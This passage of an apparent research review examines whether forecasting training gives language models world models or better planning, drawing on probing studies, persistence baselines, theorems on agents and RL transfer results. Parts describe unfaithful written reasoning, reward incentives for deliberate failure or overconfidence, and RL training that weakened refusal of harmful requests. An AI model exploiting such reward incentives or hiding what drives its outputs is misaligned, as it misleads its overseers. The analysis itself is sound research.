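The same group also tested transformers on Othello by giving each board position a random label, yes or no, and fine-tuning each network on 100 labelled examples. If a network used the board position to generalise, it would give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer pretrained on 20 million games scored 0.703 and one without pretraining scored 0.708.

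This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, whose probes showed that the network represents the board and uses it to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues asked whether the network also uses the board when it learns something new from a few examples. They explain its failure to do so by arguing that it sorts positions by which moves are legal, so it is more likely to treat different boards alike if they allow the same moves. When they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board, the boards the networks produced were often wrong but still allowed the right set of moves. This fits the theory of sufficient statistics, since predicting legal moves doesn't always require the whole board.

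Their appendix also contains evidence for transfer, which matters more for the worry about forecasting. They fine-tuned transformers on three new questions about the board and measured accuracy:

| Question | Never trained on games | Trained on games first |
|---|---|---|
| Are there more black or white discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
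| Does Black have more discs along the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Learning to predict moves therefore helped the network with tasks it had not been trained for, even though its model of the board was incomplete. Learning to forecast could likewise improve a language model's general ability without giving it a full world model, so failing a strict test like the one on orbits would not rule out gains on other tasks.

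### Why accuracy can favour the ellipse

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) trace part of the orbit result to how Vafa and colleagues presented the data. Vafa's team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins are close together in space. It learned this only roughly, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to compute a force that depends on distance.

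Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors did not build up. The network still did not represent forces precisely. How well it represented them depended on how many past positions it could use. The figures below are R² values, where 1 means a linear probe recovered the quantity perfectly.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse | Long-range predictions |
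|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | more accurate |

With a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt².

A network given only two positions has the first two terms and must work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Given 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Fitting an ellipse is also less sensitive to noise, so training for accuracy does not favor Newton's method.

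Their setting was simpler than the original, with one planet and a sun whose mass never changed. They used only probes to look for forces and did not repeat the fine-tuning tests, so nobody knows whether the network that computed forces would have done better on new tasks.

Developers train event forecasters in conditions closer to the 100-position case. They supply as much relevant news as they can and reward the model for accuracy. If it can do well by matching a situation to similar past ones, the reward gives it no incentive to work out the causes.

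*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* claims that standard next-word training doesn't produce compact world models. It proposes training the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next word. No event forecaster described so far uses this method.

### What probes find inside a forecaster

In July 2026, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues applied probes to event forecasters in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. Goodfire, which studies the internals of neural networks, and Eternis, which builds forecasting models, collaborated on the study. Goodfire's AI research agent ran the experiments with human feedback. The main subject was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which Eternis trained from Qwen3-8B, the same model OpenForecaster started from. The questions came from OpenForesight.

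The probes estimated whether the model's answer would turn out to be right. Their calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When its stated confidence was 93%, the model was right 70% of the time. But the probes were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If one of each is picked at random, the right answer has the higher score 75.6% of the time with the probe and 75.8% with the stated confidence. The probes therefore mostly improved calibration, and a correction fitted to the model's stated probabilities might do the same.

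GLM-4.5-Air, the model from which AlphaBet started, gave a different result. Its probe ranked right answers above wrong ones 78.3% of the time, while its stated confidence did so only 69.1% of the time. Nobody had trained this copy to forecast, so forecasting training may be what teaches a model to report what its internal activity already contains. That would fit AlphaBet's large gain in reporting. But GLM-4.5-Air and the Eternis model differ in many other ways, so a proper test would compare the Eternis model with Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from.

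Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning reflects what drives the forecast. They removed one news article at a time from the prompt. In 460 cases this moved the model's stated probability by more than five points, but in 107 of those the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. They then had a larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters, answer without reasoning. It gave the same answer as it did after reasoning on 67% of the test questions and stated nearly the same confidence. Its accuracy was only 1.9 points higher when it reasoned first.

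These findings count against the idea that the written reasoning works through how events will unfold, but they don't settle whether the model has a world model. Othello-GPT tracks the board without writing any reasoning. The probes in this study recovered only whether an answer was correct, while the Othello probes recovered the state of the game. An equivalent probe of a forecaster would look for something like whether a governing coalition still has a majority when no article reports it.

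### Forecasting before any forecasting training

Some of the ability to forecast may come from ordinary language training. *Forecasting Emerges from Auto-Regressive Pretraining*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, studied Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model that had not yet been trained on time series. The paper reports that one linear map from the model's internal activity turns ordinary text into number sequences that resemble real time series and can serve as simple forecasts. Once training on time series began, the model improved immediately, while in an identical network that started from random weights, early updates worked against each other.

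*Language Pretraining Gives Structured Forecasters a Sequential Prior* made a similar comparison on GiftEval, a time-series forecasting benchmark, and also found a large early advantage for the pretrained model. Changing only a small part of its weights recovered most of the benefit.

Both results concern numbers such as sales or temperatures. Models could be carrying over from text a general sense of how sequences trend and repeat, which requires no knowledge of causes. The results still bear on the dual-use worry. If language training supplies most of the structure and later training only adapts it, outcome-based reinforcement learning may bring out abilities a model already has more than it creates new ones.

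### When the best forecast is that nothing changes

A model can also score well at predicting the future because the future usually resembles the present. Maheshwari (2026), in *Prediction or Persistence?*, tested this on models that predict video. Each model received a few seconds of household activity and had to pick the true continuation from 11 clips of the same video, so guessing would succeed 9.1% of the time. Maheshwari compared each model with a copy that had its prediction module switched off and picked the clip most similar to its input.

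| Model | With the prediction module | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 73.6% | 44.4% |
| V-JEPA 2, larger version | 43.7% | 39.6% |
| V-JEPA 2, smaller version | 42.4% | 39.6% |

V-JEPA 2 scored more than four times better than chance, but its prediction module contributed only three or four points. When the clip to predict was one second long, the smaller version did worse with the module (45.2%) than without it (50.0%). Maheshwari recommends that researchers always report a future-prediction score beside the score from assuming that things stay as they are, known as persistence.

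The experiment covers only video, but the problem is easy to reproduce with event questions. Many of them ask whether something will happen by a deadline, and usually it doesn't. In the Metaculus tournament from which Mantic took its base rate, 18.8% of the questions resolved Yes. Three forecasters who never read a question would have scored as follows:

| Forecast on every question | Correct side | Brier score |
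|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 0.250 |
| 0% | 81.2% | 0.188 |
| 18.8% | 81.2% | 0.153 |

The Polymarket price scored 0.151 in the test by Turtel and colleagues. Someone who knew only the base rate could get almost the same score in this tournament, though the two scores can't be compared directly because the questions were different. On the next tournament's questions, a constant forecast of 18.8% earned nearly half as many points as Mantic's trained model.

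As with *FutureWorld*, the gains here may come just from learning the base rate. If 18.8% of answers are Yes, changing every forecast from 50% to 18.8% improves the Brier score by 0.097. Future-as-Label gained less than that on Metaculus (0.068), although its test questions may have had a different share of Yes answers.

A base rate is only a crude version of persistence because it depends on how questions are worded. "Will the minister resign by June?" and "Will the minister still be in office at the end of June?" are almost the same question, but if nothing changes, the answer is No to the first and Yes to the second. A better control would have a model read each question, work out which answer follows if nothing changes, and give that answer a fixed probability, which researchers could set from earlier questions. Any gain the forecaster makes over this control comes from judging when things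 will change.

How much the objection matters depends on the kind of question:

- **Deadline questions** are the most exposed. Mantic's training questions all took this form, and so do many on prediction markets.
- **Questions about tomorrow's prices or temperatures** often have the latest value as a good answer, though the agents in *FutureWorld* scored too low for copying to explain their results.
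- **Questions written from news articles** are less exposed, because newspapers mostly report things that have changed. They have a different shortcut. Eternis-Forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the answer appeared in its news passages and 26% to 33% of the time when it did not. One OpenForesight test question asks where Club Brugge will host Rangers for a football match, and the answer is the club's usual stadium.

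Testing only on events that happened would not solve the problem. A forecaster who always says 90% gets a Brier score of 0.01 on the 18.8% of questions that resolved Yes, but 0.66 on the whole tournament. The persistence control avoids this because it covers every question.

Expecting things to stay the same is often sound judgement, and a model with a good world model would do it too. High scores on deadline questions are therefore weak evidence that a model has one.

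### A test nobody appears to have run

Researchers could adapt the Othello and orbit experiments to models trained to forecast. They could compare Qwen3-8B with OpenForecaster, since both are public. As with the calibration results, a third copy trained on quiz questions would separate the effect of forecasting from that of the reward.

The test needs a world whose true state is recorded, such as the strategy games that Merrill and colleagues used. Suppose that two empires have secretly allied, and the written description of the game mentions only their troop movements and trade. The researchers would train a probe to recover the alliance from each model's internal activity. They would then edit that activity, as Li and colleagues did, so that the probe detected no alliance. If a model uses the alliance to forecast, it should then predict more border attacks and less trade. These changes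 should roughly match what happens when the researchers rerun the game without the alliance.

Researchers could add the test by Vafa and colleagues, in which each model learns a new task, such as estimating which city is most likely to fall, from 100 examples. If OpenForecaster learned the task faster than Qwen3-8B and the quiz-trained copy, forecasting training would have given it something general. The persistence control would show how much of any forecasting gain came from expecting fewer changes.

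Nobody appears to have published a test like this. Sarfati and colleagues probed a trained forecaster, but only for whether its answers were correct. Merrill and colleagues had suitable games but didn't test a model trained on resolved questions. OpenForecaster became better calibrated on exams, but that doesn't show whether it has a world model.

A positive result in the game would be strong evidence, because the models would have applied a skill learned from news to an invented world. A negative result would be harder to interpret, since a model could have learned how coalitions work in real parliaments and still fail to recognise an alliance between two computer-controlled empires. Nobody has a complete record of real governments' intentions, so researchers can't run the same test on them.

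## Agents that predict the results of their own actions

A language model's forecasts during training don't affect the news events it predicts, so it can score well by learning which events tend to occur together. A planner needs to know how likely an event is if it acts, and that probability can differ from the one a forecaster would give the same event.

### What an early election predicts, and what it causes

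Suppose that 100 governments can each call an early election, and that 60 have good polls and 40 have bad ones. Governments mostly call elections they expect to win, so 45 of the 60 with good polls call one, and 36 of those win. Only 5 of the 40 with bad polls call one, and 1 of those wins.

Of the 50 governments that called an early election, 37 won, so calling one predicts a win 74% of the time. Suppose a new law forces all 100 governments to call one. If the polls matter as much as before, 80% of the 60 governments ahead in the polls will win, and 20% of the 40 behind, which makes 56 wins. The 74% win rate was 18 points higher because governments that were ahead were more likely to choose an early election.

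A planner also needs to know what happens to governments that wait. The bottom row below gives assumed results for these governments, in which 9 of the 15 with good polls and 14 of the 35 with bad polls went on to win.

| | Called early | Waited |
|---|---|---|
| Good polls | 36 of 45 won (80%) | 9 of 15 won (60%) |
| Bad polls | 1 of 5 won (20%) | 14 of 35 won (40%) |
| All that made this choice | 74% | 46% |
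| If every government had to make this choice | 56% | 52% |

In the raw record, calling an early election appears to add 28 points, but when the choice is forced on every government, the average benefit is 4 points. That average is a poor guide for any one government, because calling early adds 20 points when the polls are good and subtracts 20 when they are bad.

Outcome-based training teaches a model the first number, 74%. If the model knows only that a government has called an early election, 74% is the best forecast, because the question is about a government that chose to call one. Answering 56% would worsen the model's expected Brier score by 0.18², or about 0.03. The same is true of the conditional question "If the government calls an early election, will it win?" It gets an answer only when a government calls an election, so its answers also average 74%.

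More information narrows the gap between the forecaster's estimates and the planner's. A forecaster that has read the polls can answer 80% or 20%, which in this example are also the planner's numbers. Training a model to find the polls would therefore help a planner. A gap remains when something that influenced the decision never reached the news. If a prime minister calls an election despite bad public polls, a forecaster should suspect that private polls look better and raise its estimate. Another prime minister with the same public polls would gain nothing by copying the decision.

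Some resolved questions do teach a model how likely an outcome is if an agent takes a given action, which is the probability a planner needs. In a randomised medical trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so questions about the result are about the drug's effect. The gene-editing data that Bereket and Leskovec used has a similar advantage, because experimenters deliberately reduced each gene's activity. Such questions are rare in datasets built from prediction markets and news articles.

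An agent can learn the effects of actions more easily from its own actions than from other people's. Zhu distinguishes models that learn from passive observations, such as videos, from models that learn from records of which action someone took and what followed. The election example shows that records of other people's actions can still mislead, because those people may have known something the records leave out. When an agent chooses an action itself, using only what it has seen so far, its own history contains everything that influenced the choice. It can compare similar situations in which it acted differently and attribute the difference in results to the action.

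### Competence at many goals requires a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, connect acting and predicting with a theorem. It shows that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate model of what its actions do. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- **The world** has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
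- **The agent** sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same situation.
- **The goals** are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, and a goal may offer alternative sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n.
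- **The agent's competence** has a lower limit. On every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate.

Let P be the probability that a particular action in one state leads to another particular state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can work out an estimate of P whose error is at most

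√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For an action that works half the time, the formula gives these limits:

| Depth of goals | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24 points | 32 points |
| 101 | 7.5 points | 10 points |
| 1,001 | 2.4 points | 3.2 points |

The number of steps in the goals an agent can achieve matters more for the accuracy of its model than how reliably it achieves them. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible agent on goals with 1,001 steps must contain a better model than one that is nearly perfect on goals with 11. However, even an agent that can achieve long goals may model rare events poorly. If an action has a 1% chance of causing an accident, an agent with a 10% failure rate on 101-step goals could be off by 1.5 percentage points, so its model might give the accident a probability of zero.

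The proof gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose that a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The agent achieves its goal if it presses a red button and then opens the door at most twice in ten pulls, or if it presses a blue button and then opens it more than twice. It has to press a button first, so its choice shows which result it treats as more likely. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, so a competent agent presses blue. If the limit rises to three openings, the chance is 65%, and it presses red. If an agent always picks the better bet and switches between two and three, the lever must work between about 26% and 36% of the time. More pulls narrow the range. An agent with some failure rate may pick the wrong button when the two chances are close, which makes the switching point less exact.

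The researchers tested the method on a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour and used longer records to produce agents that could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The model the researchers recovered from the agents' choices still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate given by the formula.

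This method recovers what each action leads to, whereas the Othello probes recover only the current state. It needs only the agent's choices, so it could work on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

The result depends on goals that extend over several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the next state even if the probabilities can't be inferred from its choices. An agent that only reacts to its immediate situation therefore doesn't need a world model of this kind.

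### Why the theorem does not run backwards

The worry about forecasting training is that learning to predict will make a model better at acting. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that acts well must have a predictive model, but their theorem doesn't show that having a predictive model makes an agent act well. For example, a beginner who knows the rules of chess can predict exactly what each move does to the board, but will still lose to someone who can plan.

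A good model can make planning possible, but the agent still has to calculate the plan. Richens and colleagues write that an accurate model could support good behaviour on any well-defined goal, and in a world with 20 states, a computer can calculate the best plan directly from a table of probabilities. With five actions to choose from at each step, there are about 95 trillion different 20-step plans. Standard methods avoid checking every one, but they need a manageable list of states, which nobody has for a trade negotiation. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could learn its world well and still fail through errors in planning. Where the theorem applies, it shows that the agent's choices contain a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

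The kind of model also matters, because the theorem's probabilities describe what happens when the agent takes an action. A forecaster trained on elections that governments chose to call may have learned 74%, which is the wrong number for that table.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, so the result also covers agents that sometimes choose at random and worlds that the agent sees only in part. It also shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough to recover the model, so goals with a huge number of alternatives are no longer needed. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires a failure rate below 50%. In the lever example, an agent that picks its button by tossing a coin succeeds half the time whatever the limit on openings is, which is always at least half as often as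 the best agent, but its choices give no information about the lever.

One odd case in the extended proof weakens the link between these goals and planning. If every state looks the same to the agent, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, because the goals have no time limit and the agent will eventually pull the lever the required number of times. The only skill it needs is in the first choice between the buttons, which takes one good forecast about its own random wandering. Cifuentes points this out and suggests that a penalty for slowness could make the result false. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, prove a similar result for partly visible worlds in which the agent can start again and repeat its tests.

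An earlier theorem is more relevant to the difference between 74% and 56%. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that keeps making good decisions across a large set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. A law that forces every government to call an election would be such a change. A forecaster trained on voluntary elections would still predict 74%, and anyone who relied on it would make bad decisions. If training included enough changes like this, a model would need to understand causes to do well. Event questions from a single year include few such changes, and a model can score well on the other questions without that understanding.

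### Three stages of learning to look ahead

Some developers now train agents to say what will happen before they act. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, published in June, worked with a model of 2 billion parameters that Tencent had developed. They trained it in three stages:

1. **Mid-training.** This stage comes between general language training and training on specific tasks. The model read 200 billion tokens of recorded attempts by agents at research, mathematics, programming and other tasks. At random points in the research and mathematics records, the researchers inserted a passage that describes the steps ahead, what is still missing, and the chance of success. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote these passages after seeing how each attempt continued, with instructions not to give away names or answers.
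2. **Learning the format.** The model trained on about 4,000 search attempts and 2,000 mathematics attempts in which the same kind of forecast appears in a fixed layout before each action.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model earned reward for solving the task, for predictions that came true and for an accurate estimate of its own chance of success.

The researchers introduced the first stage because the other two did not work well without it. When they taught the forecast format to a model with only ordinary mid-training, its forecasts were plausible but did not match what happened next. They call this the format-capability gap. Before reinforcement learning, teaching the format to that model lowered its average score on search questions from 38.2 to 37.4, while teaching it to a model trained on the inserted forecasts raised the score from 39.9 to 41.8.

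The table gives results after reinforcement learning. The search score is the average over seven sets of factual questions, which the model answered by searching a copy of Wikipedia. The mathematics score is the average accuracy on problems from three years of the AIME competition, with 30 attempts at each.

| Mid-training | Later training | Search | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No forecasts | 46.1 | 28.0 |
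| Ordinary | Forecasts in the set format | 47.0 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary | Best rival method | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| With inserted forecasts | No forecasts | 45.2 | 27.8 |
| With inserted forecasts | Forecasts in the set format | 49.1 | 28.4 |
| With inserted forecasts | Forecasts, with reward for accuracy | 50.6 | 29.5 |

The full method beat ordinary training by 4.5 points on search and 1.5 on mathematics. The mid-training did not help unless the model also wrote forecasts, and writing forecasts helped little without the mid-training. Rewarding accurate forecasts added a further 1.5 points on search and 1.1 on mathematics. The scores have no error bars, and the three years of the AIME contain only 90 problems, so the mathematics gains could be partly luck.

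Zhang and colleagues' full method beat ordinary training by an average of 5.7 points on the three single-step question sets and 3.6 on the four multi-step ones. These results do not support their claim that looking ahead helps most on questions that take several steps, such as finding the co-founder of a theatre company and then that person's year of birth. A general improvement in how the model searches would explain the results at least as well as better planning.

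The reward for correct predictions is also easy to earn. The model summarises its forecast in keywords and gets the reward if they turn up in what follows. In one training example, about the clown company Litsedei, the keywords are "information", "retrieval", "co-founder", "Litsedei" and "theatre". Several of these come from the question, and any reasonable search would produce them without the model foreseeing anything.

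### Forecasting one's own success

The third reward in *Internalizing the Future* is the closest link to forecasting training. Before each action, the model states the probability q that it will solve the task. The reward uses Damani and colleagues' formula for quiz answers, 1 − (1 − q)² for success and −q² for failure. The quiz model states its confidence after giving its answer, but here most of the work still lies ahead, so a good estimate requires some idea of how the work will go.

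An agent that forecasts its own success can change the outcome, which creates a problem that does not arise with news events. Under the plain Brier score, an agent with a 30% chance of solving a task would lose 0.21 on average by trying and reporting its chance honestly, but nothing by forecasting 0% and failing on purpose. The formula in *Internalizing the Future* gives the deliberate failure a score of 0 and the honest attempt an average of 0.09, so the agent does better by trying.

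A second use of q is riskier. The model's actions earn extra reward when its stated confidence is higher than in the other attempts at the same point. An agent could raise this bonus by becoming overconfident, and only the accuracy reward discourages this. The training also divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. As in the forecasting runs that Bereket and Leskovec criticised, this could push the estimates towards 0% and 100% when all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail.

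Zhang and colleagues report that the model's confidence fell when it noticed a mistake and stayed low on hard problems, but they support this with individual examples. They give no calibration error alongside their main results. The higher task scores show that the method as a whole helped, but they don't measure how well the model predicts its own success.

### Prediction error as part of the reward

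*WMLLM* (Li, Ran and colleagues, September 2026) used prediction in a search for useful molecules. The agent, based on Qwen3-8B, proposes a molecule and then predicts its overall score and five of its properties: how hard it is to make, how much it resembles a drug, and how strongly it should act on each of three proteins. An evaluation program then calculates the true values, and the agent uses them to propose a better molecule.

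During training, 80% of the reward for each proposal comes from the molecule's overall score and 20% from the accuracy of the prediction. The best proposal in an attempt sets the reward for the whole attempt, and GRPO compares eight attempts at a time. Each method could evaluate only 3,000 molecules. The scores below are the mean and standard deviation, over five runs, of the score of the best molecule found.

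| Method | Best molecule |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, proposing without tools | 4.088 ± 0.201 |
| Qwen3-32B, proposing without tools | 4.172 ± 0.171 |
| Best specialised method (GFlowNet) | 4.214 ± 0.222 |
| Qwen3-8B with tools, no predictions | 4.071 ± 0.106 |
| Qwen3-8B with tools, predicting first | 4.329 ± 0.092 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 4.385 ± 0.130 |

Requiring a prediction, without any training, raised the score by 0.258, which is about four standard errors and more than four fifths of the total gain over the agent with tools. Reinforcement learning added only 0.056, less than one standard error. Requiring predictions probably helped because it makes the model think about a molecule's properties before it uses an evaluation. However, the same requirement slightly lowered the score of the older Qwen2.5-7B without tools.

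The experiments do not show whether the reward for accurate predictions helped. Li and colleagues did not run the molecule search with reinforcement learning but without the prediction reward. In three further tasks they compared the full method with a version that neither made predictions nor earned reward for them, so the two effects cannot be separated. With 100 evaluations per task, the full method did better on each:

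- **Packing circles.** The agent fits 26 circles into a square and tries to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The total rose from 2.503 to 2.620.
- **Sums and differences.** The agent builds a set of whole numbers that produces many different sums and few different differences. The score rose from 1.060 to 1.093.
- **Large determinants.** The agent fills a 29-by-29 grid with 1 and −1 to make its determinant as large as possible. The result rose from 86% to 93% of the theoretical maximum.

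The paper also reports a test on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, where the score rose from 30.0 to 43.6. This is the most interesting result for general planning, because household tasks involve a sequence of actions towards a goal. The paper describes the result as preliminary and gives few details of the set-up.

The prediction reward can lead the agent to propose worse molecules because it can predict their results more accurately. Forecasting training on news cannot have this side effect, because the model doesn't choose the events it is tested on. Prediction accuracy makes up 20% of the reward. If molecules are scored from 0 to 1, one that scores 0.9 with a prediction accuracy of 0.5 earns 0.82, while one that scores 0.8 earns 0.84 if the agent predicts it perfectly. The effect should be modest at this weight, but it would grow if prediction counted for more.

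Both systems learned from the results of their own actions, which came back almost immediately. *Internalizing the Future* and *WMLLM* give some evidence that predicting the results of actions helps an agent choose between them. Neither group trained its model on news events or tested whether it had become better at forecasting them.

### "If I do X, will I regret it?"

Levy's published work on a forecasting agent that searches a date-limited web comes closest to connecting training on real events with training on the results of the model's own actions. Levy trained the last two versions of the model on both Metaculus questions and personal decision questions of the form "If I do X, will I regret it?" and reports that these versions seemed to generalize best to new Metaculus questions.

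The result is weak evidence about the effect of the decision questions themselves. The last two versions also trained on a wider range of Metaculus questions than before, so the improvement may have come from those. Levy's published test measured forecasts of public events, and no separate test measured whether the model gave better advice or made better plans. Levy also does not say how many decision questions there were or how their answers were found.

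Decision questions have the same weakness as the election record. Suppose that 30% of people who move abroad for a job regret it. Most of them wanted to go, so the figure is a poor guide for someone whose employer is insisting. It also leaves out the people who turned down such a job. If half of them regret staying, a 30% risk of regret is a reason to go. A model rewarded for predicting regret among people who took an action learns nothing directly about the people who didn't.

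Levy suggests going further and having a model predict what users would have been happy with after following its advice. A model trained on what happened to people who took its advice would learn from its own recommendations, much as WMLLM learns from its own molecules, and would be closer to planning than any of the forecasters described so far. But it could also learn to recommend cautious choices that people rarely regret, even when better ones were available.

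No published study appears to have tested whether a model trained on event questions plans better, or measured how well such a model predicts its own success at a long task. Researchers could give AlphaBet and the model it came from, GLM-4.5-Air, the same household or programming tasks and ask each, before it starts, how likely it is to finish. If AlphaBet's estimates were better but it finished no more tasks, it would have gained calibration. If it finished more, that would be the first direct evidence that forecasting training improves planning. Detecting a difference of five percentage points in completion rate at two standard errors would take about 800 independent tasks per model.

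A second test could use the strategy game in which Merrill and colleagues tested forecasts. Researchers could let the computer players choose when to declare war and train a model on the results, then start wars at random and ask the model who will win. If it still predicted the win rate of players who chose when to declare war, it would have learned the equivalent of 74%, and a player who planned with its forecasts would start too many wars.

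## Mathematics and code as a comparison: how far reinforcement learning gains spread

Researchers have tested models trained on mathematics and code on a much wider range of tasks than any trained forecaster, and they often trained these models with the same algorithm used for forecasters, GRPO. The results are the best available guide to what forecasting training might do, but they conflict.

### The same mathematics problems, two models

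Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models on 48,000 mathematics problems. Qwen3-14B-Base had learned only to predict text, while Google had already trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to follow instructions. Each model trained for 200 steps of GRPO, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. A second copy of the Qwen model trained on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

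| Benchmark | Qwen before | After mathematics | After mathematics and code | Gemma before | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
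| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 61.2 | 60.2 |

After training on mathematics alone, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and Gemma on four. On eight of the 14, one model improved while the other got worse. Gemma gained only two points on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, so it may have learned less that could carry over to other tasks. The scores have no error bars, so some of the smaller changes may be noise.

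ACPBench is the most relevant benchmark to the worry about forecasting because it tests reasoning about actions and plans. Mathematics training alone raised Qwen's score by 11.8 points, and adding the programming problems raised it by another 6. Gemma's score fell by 4.3 points. Training on problems unrelated to planning can therefore raise one model's planning score substantially and lower another's.

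Some of the changes come more from how a model answers than from what it can do. One ToolUse task asks for five facts about axolotls. Before training, Qwen made one correct request to the tool. After training, it made the same request, then invented the rest of the conversation and repeated the request, which the benchmark counts as a failure. On CoQA, a reading-comprehension test, Qwen's score rose from 11.8 to 53.6. That jump is too large to come from better understanding, and the original model had probably not learned to stop after a short answer.

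Both models also became worse at refusing harmful requests, by about eight points for Qwen and one or two for Gemma on the two safety benchmarks. Training can therefore weaken safeguards without giving a model any dangerous skill. None of the forecasting studies described so far reports checking for weakened safeguards.

For comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen to imitate 40,000 worked solutions from a larger model. This raised its score on the 2024 AIME to 63.0, about twice the 33.1 it reached with reinforcement learning. But its ToolUse score fell to 4.1 and its IFEval score to 22.0, larger losses outside mathematics than reinforcement learning caused.

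### Why the same training helps one task and hurts another

Cheng and colleagues explain these results by treating reasoning as two steps, in which a language model picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training makes rewarded strategies more likely. The more the model's internal representation of a new question overlaps with its representations of the training problems, the more this preference carries over to that question.

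Suppose a model can either calculate an answer or recall it, and training on one problem raises its use of calculation there from 50% to 90%. The odds of calculating rise from 1 to 9. On a new question, training multiplies the odds by 9^c, where c is the overlap between the two questions. If c is 0.5, the odds triple, so a model that used to calculate on 40% of its attempts at the new question now does so on 67%. It then picks the right strategy 27 percentage points more often if the question needs calculation, and 27 points less often if it needs recall. A larger overlap would make either effect larger.

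This also accounts for a second disagreement. Some earlier studies found that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt but reduces the share of problems that it solves at least once in many attempts. Others found that long training increases that share. Cheng and colleagues made 1,024 attempts at each problem and found both patterns in Qwen after mathematics training:

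| Benchmark | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| BoxNet (a reasoning puzzle) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − r)^N. A strategy that works once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of solving a problem within 1,024 attempts. If training raises that rate to one in 100, success is almost certain, even though the original model could already produce the strategy. Training can also make a rare but necessary strategy rarer. The fall on the AIME comes from two of the 30 problems, one of which the original model had solved only three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once, so it could easily be due to chance.

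Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies each model used in 16 solutions to each of 240 questions. Training reduced the average number of distinct strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 solutions to the same question. The original model may already have been able to use those strategies, because a strategy it uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 solutions 44% of the time. The theory assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it can't show whether training creates new ones either.

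### Eighteen models tested outside their subject

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 open models before and after their developers trained them with reinforcement learning. They used 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.19 points in the others.

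Individual results varied widely around these averages. Outside the training subject, three models lost more than 20 points and one gained 24. Without those four, the average change is −0.3, so a typical model barely changed. Eight of the 18 models also got worse in the subject they were trained on, which suggests that some training runs went badly.

In a controlled comparison, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from one subject (mathematics, programming or knowledge-intensive questions). Overall, no copy improved significantly outside its own subject, though mathematics training helped with programming, and training on knowledge-intensive questions helped with mathematics. Neither mathematics nor programming training helped with knowledge-intensive questions. The copy trained on those questions got worse at them, which the researchers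 attribute to the lack of a shared method across law, medicine and finance.

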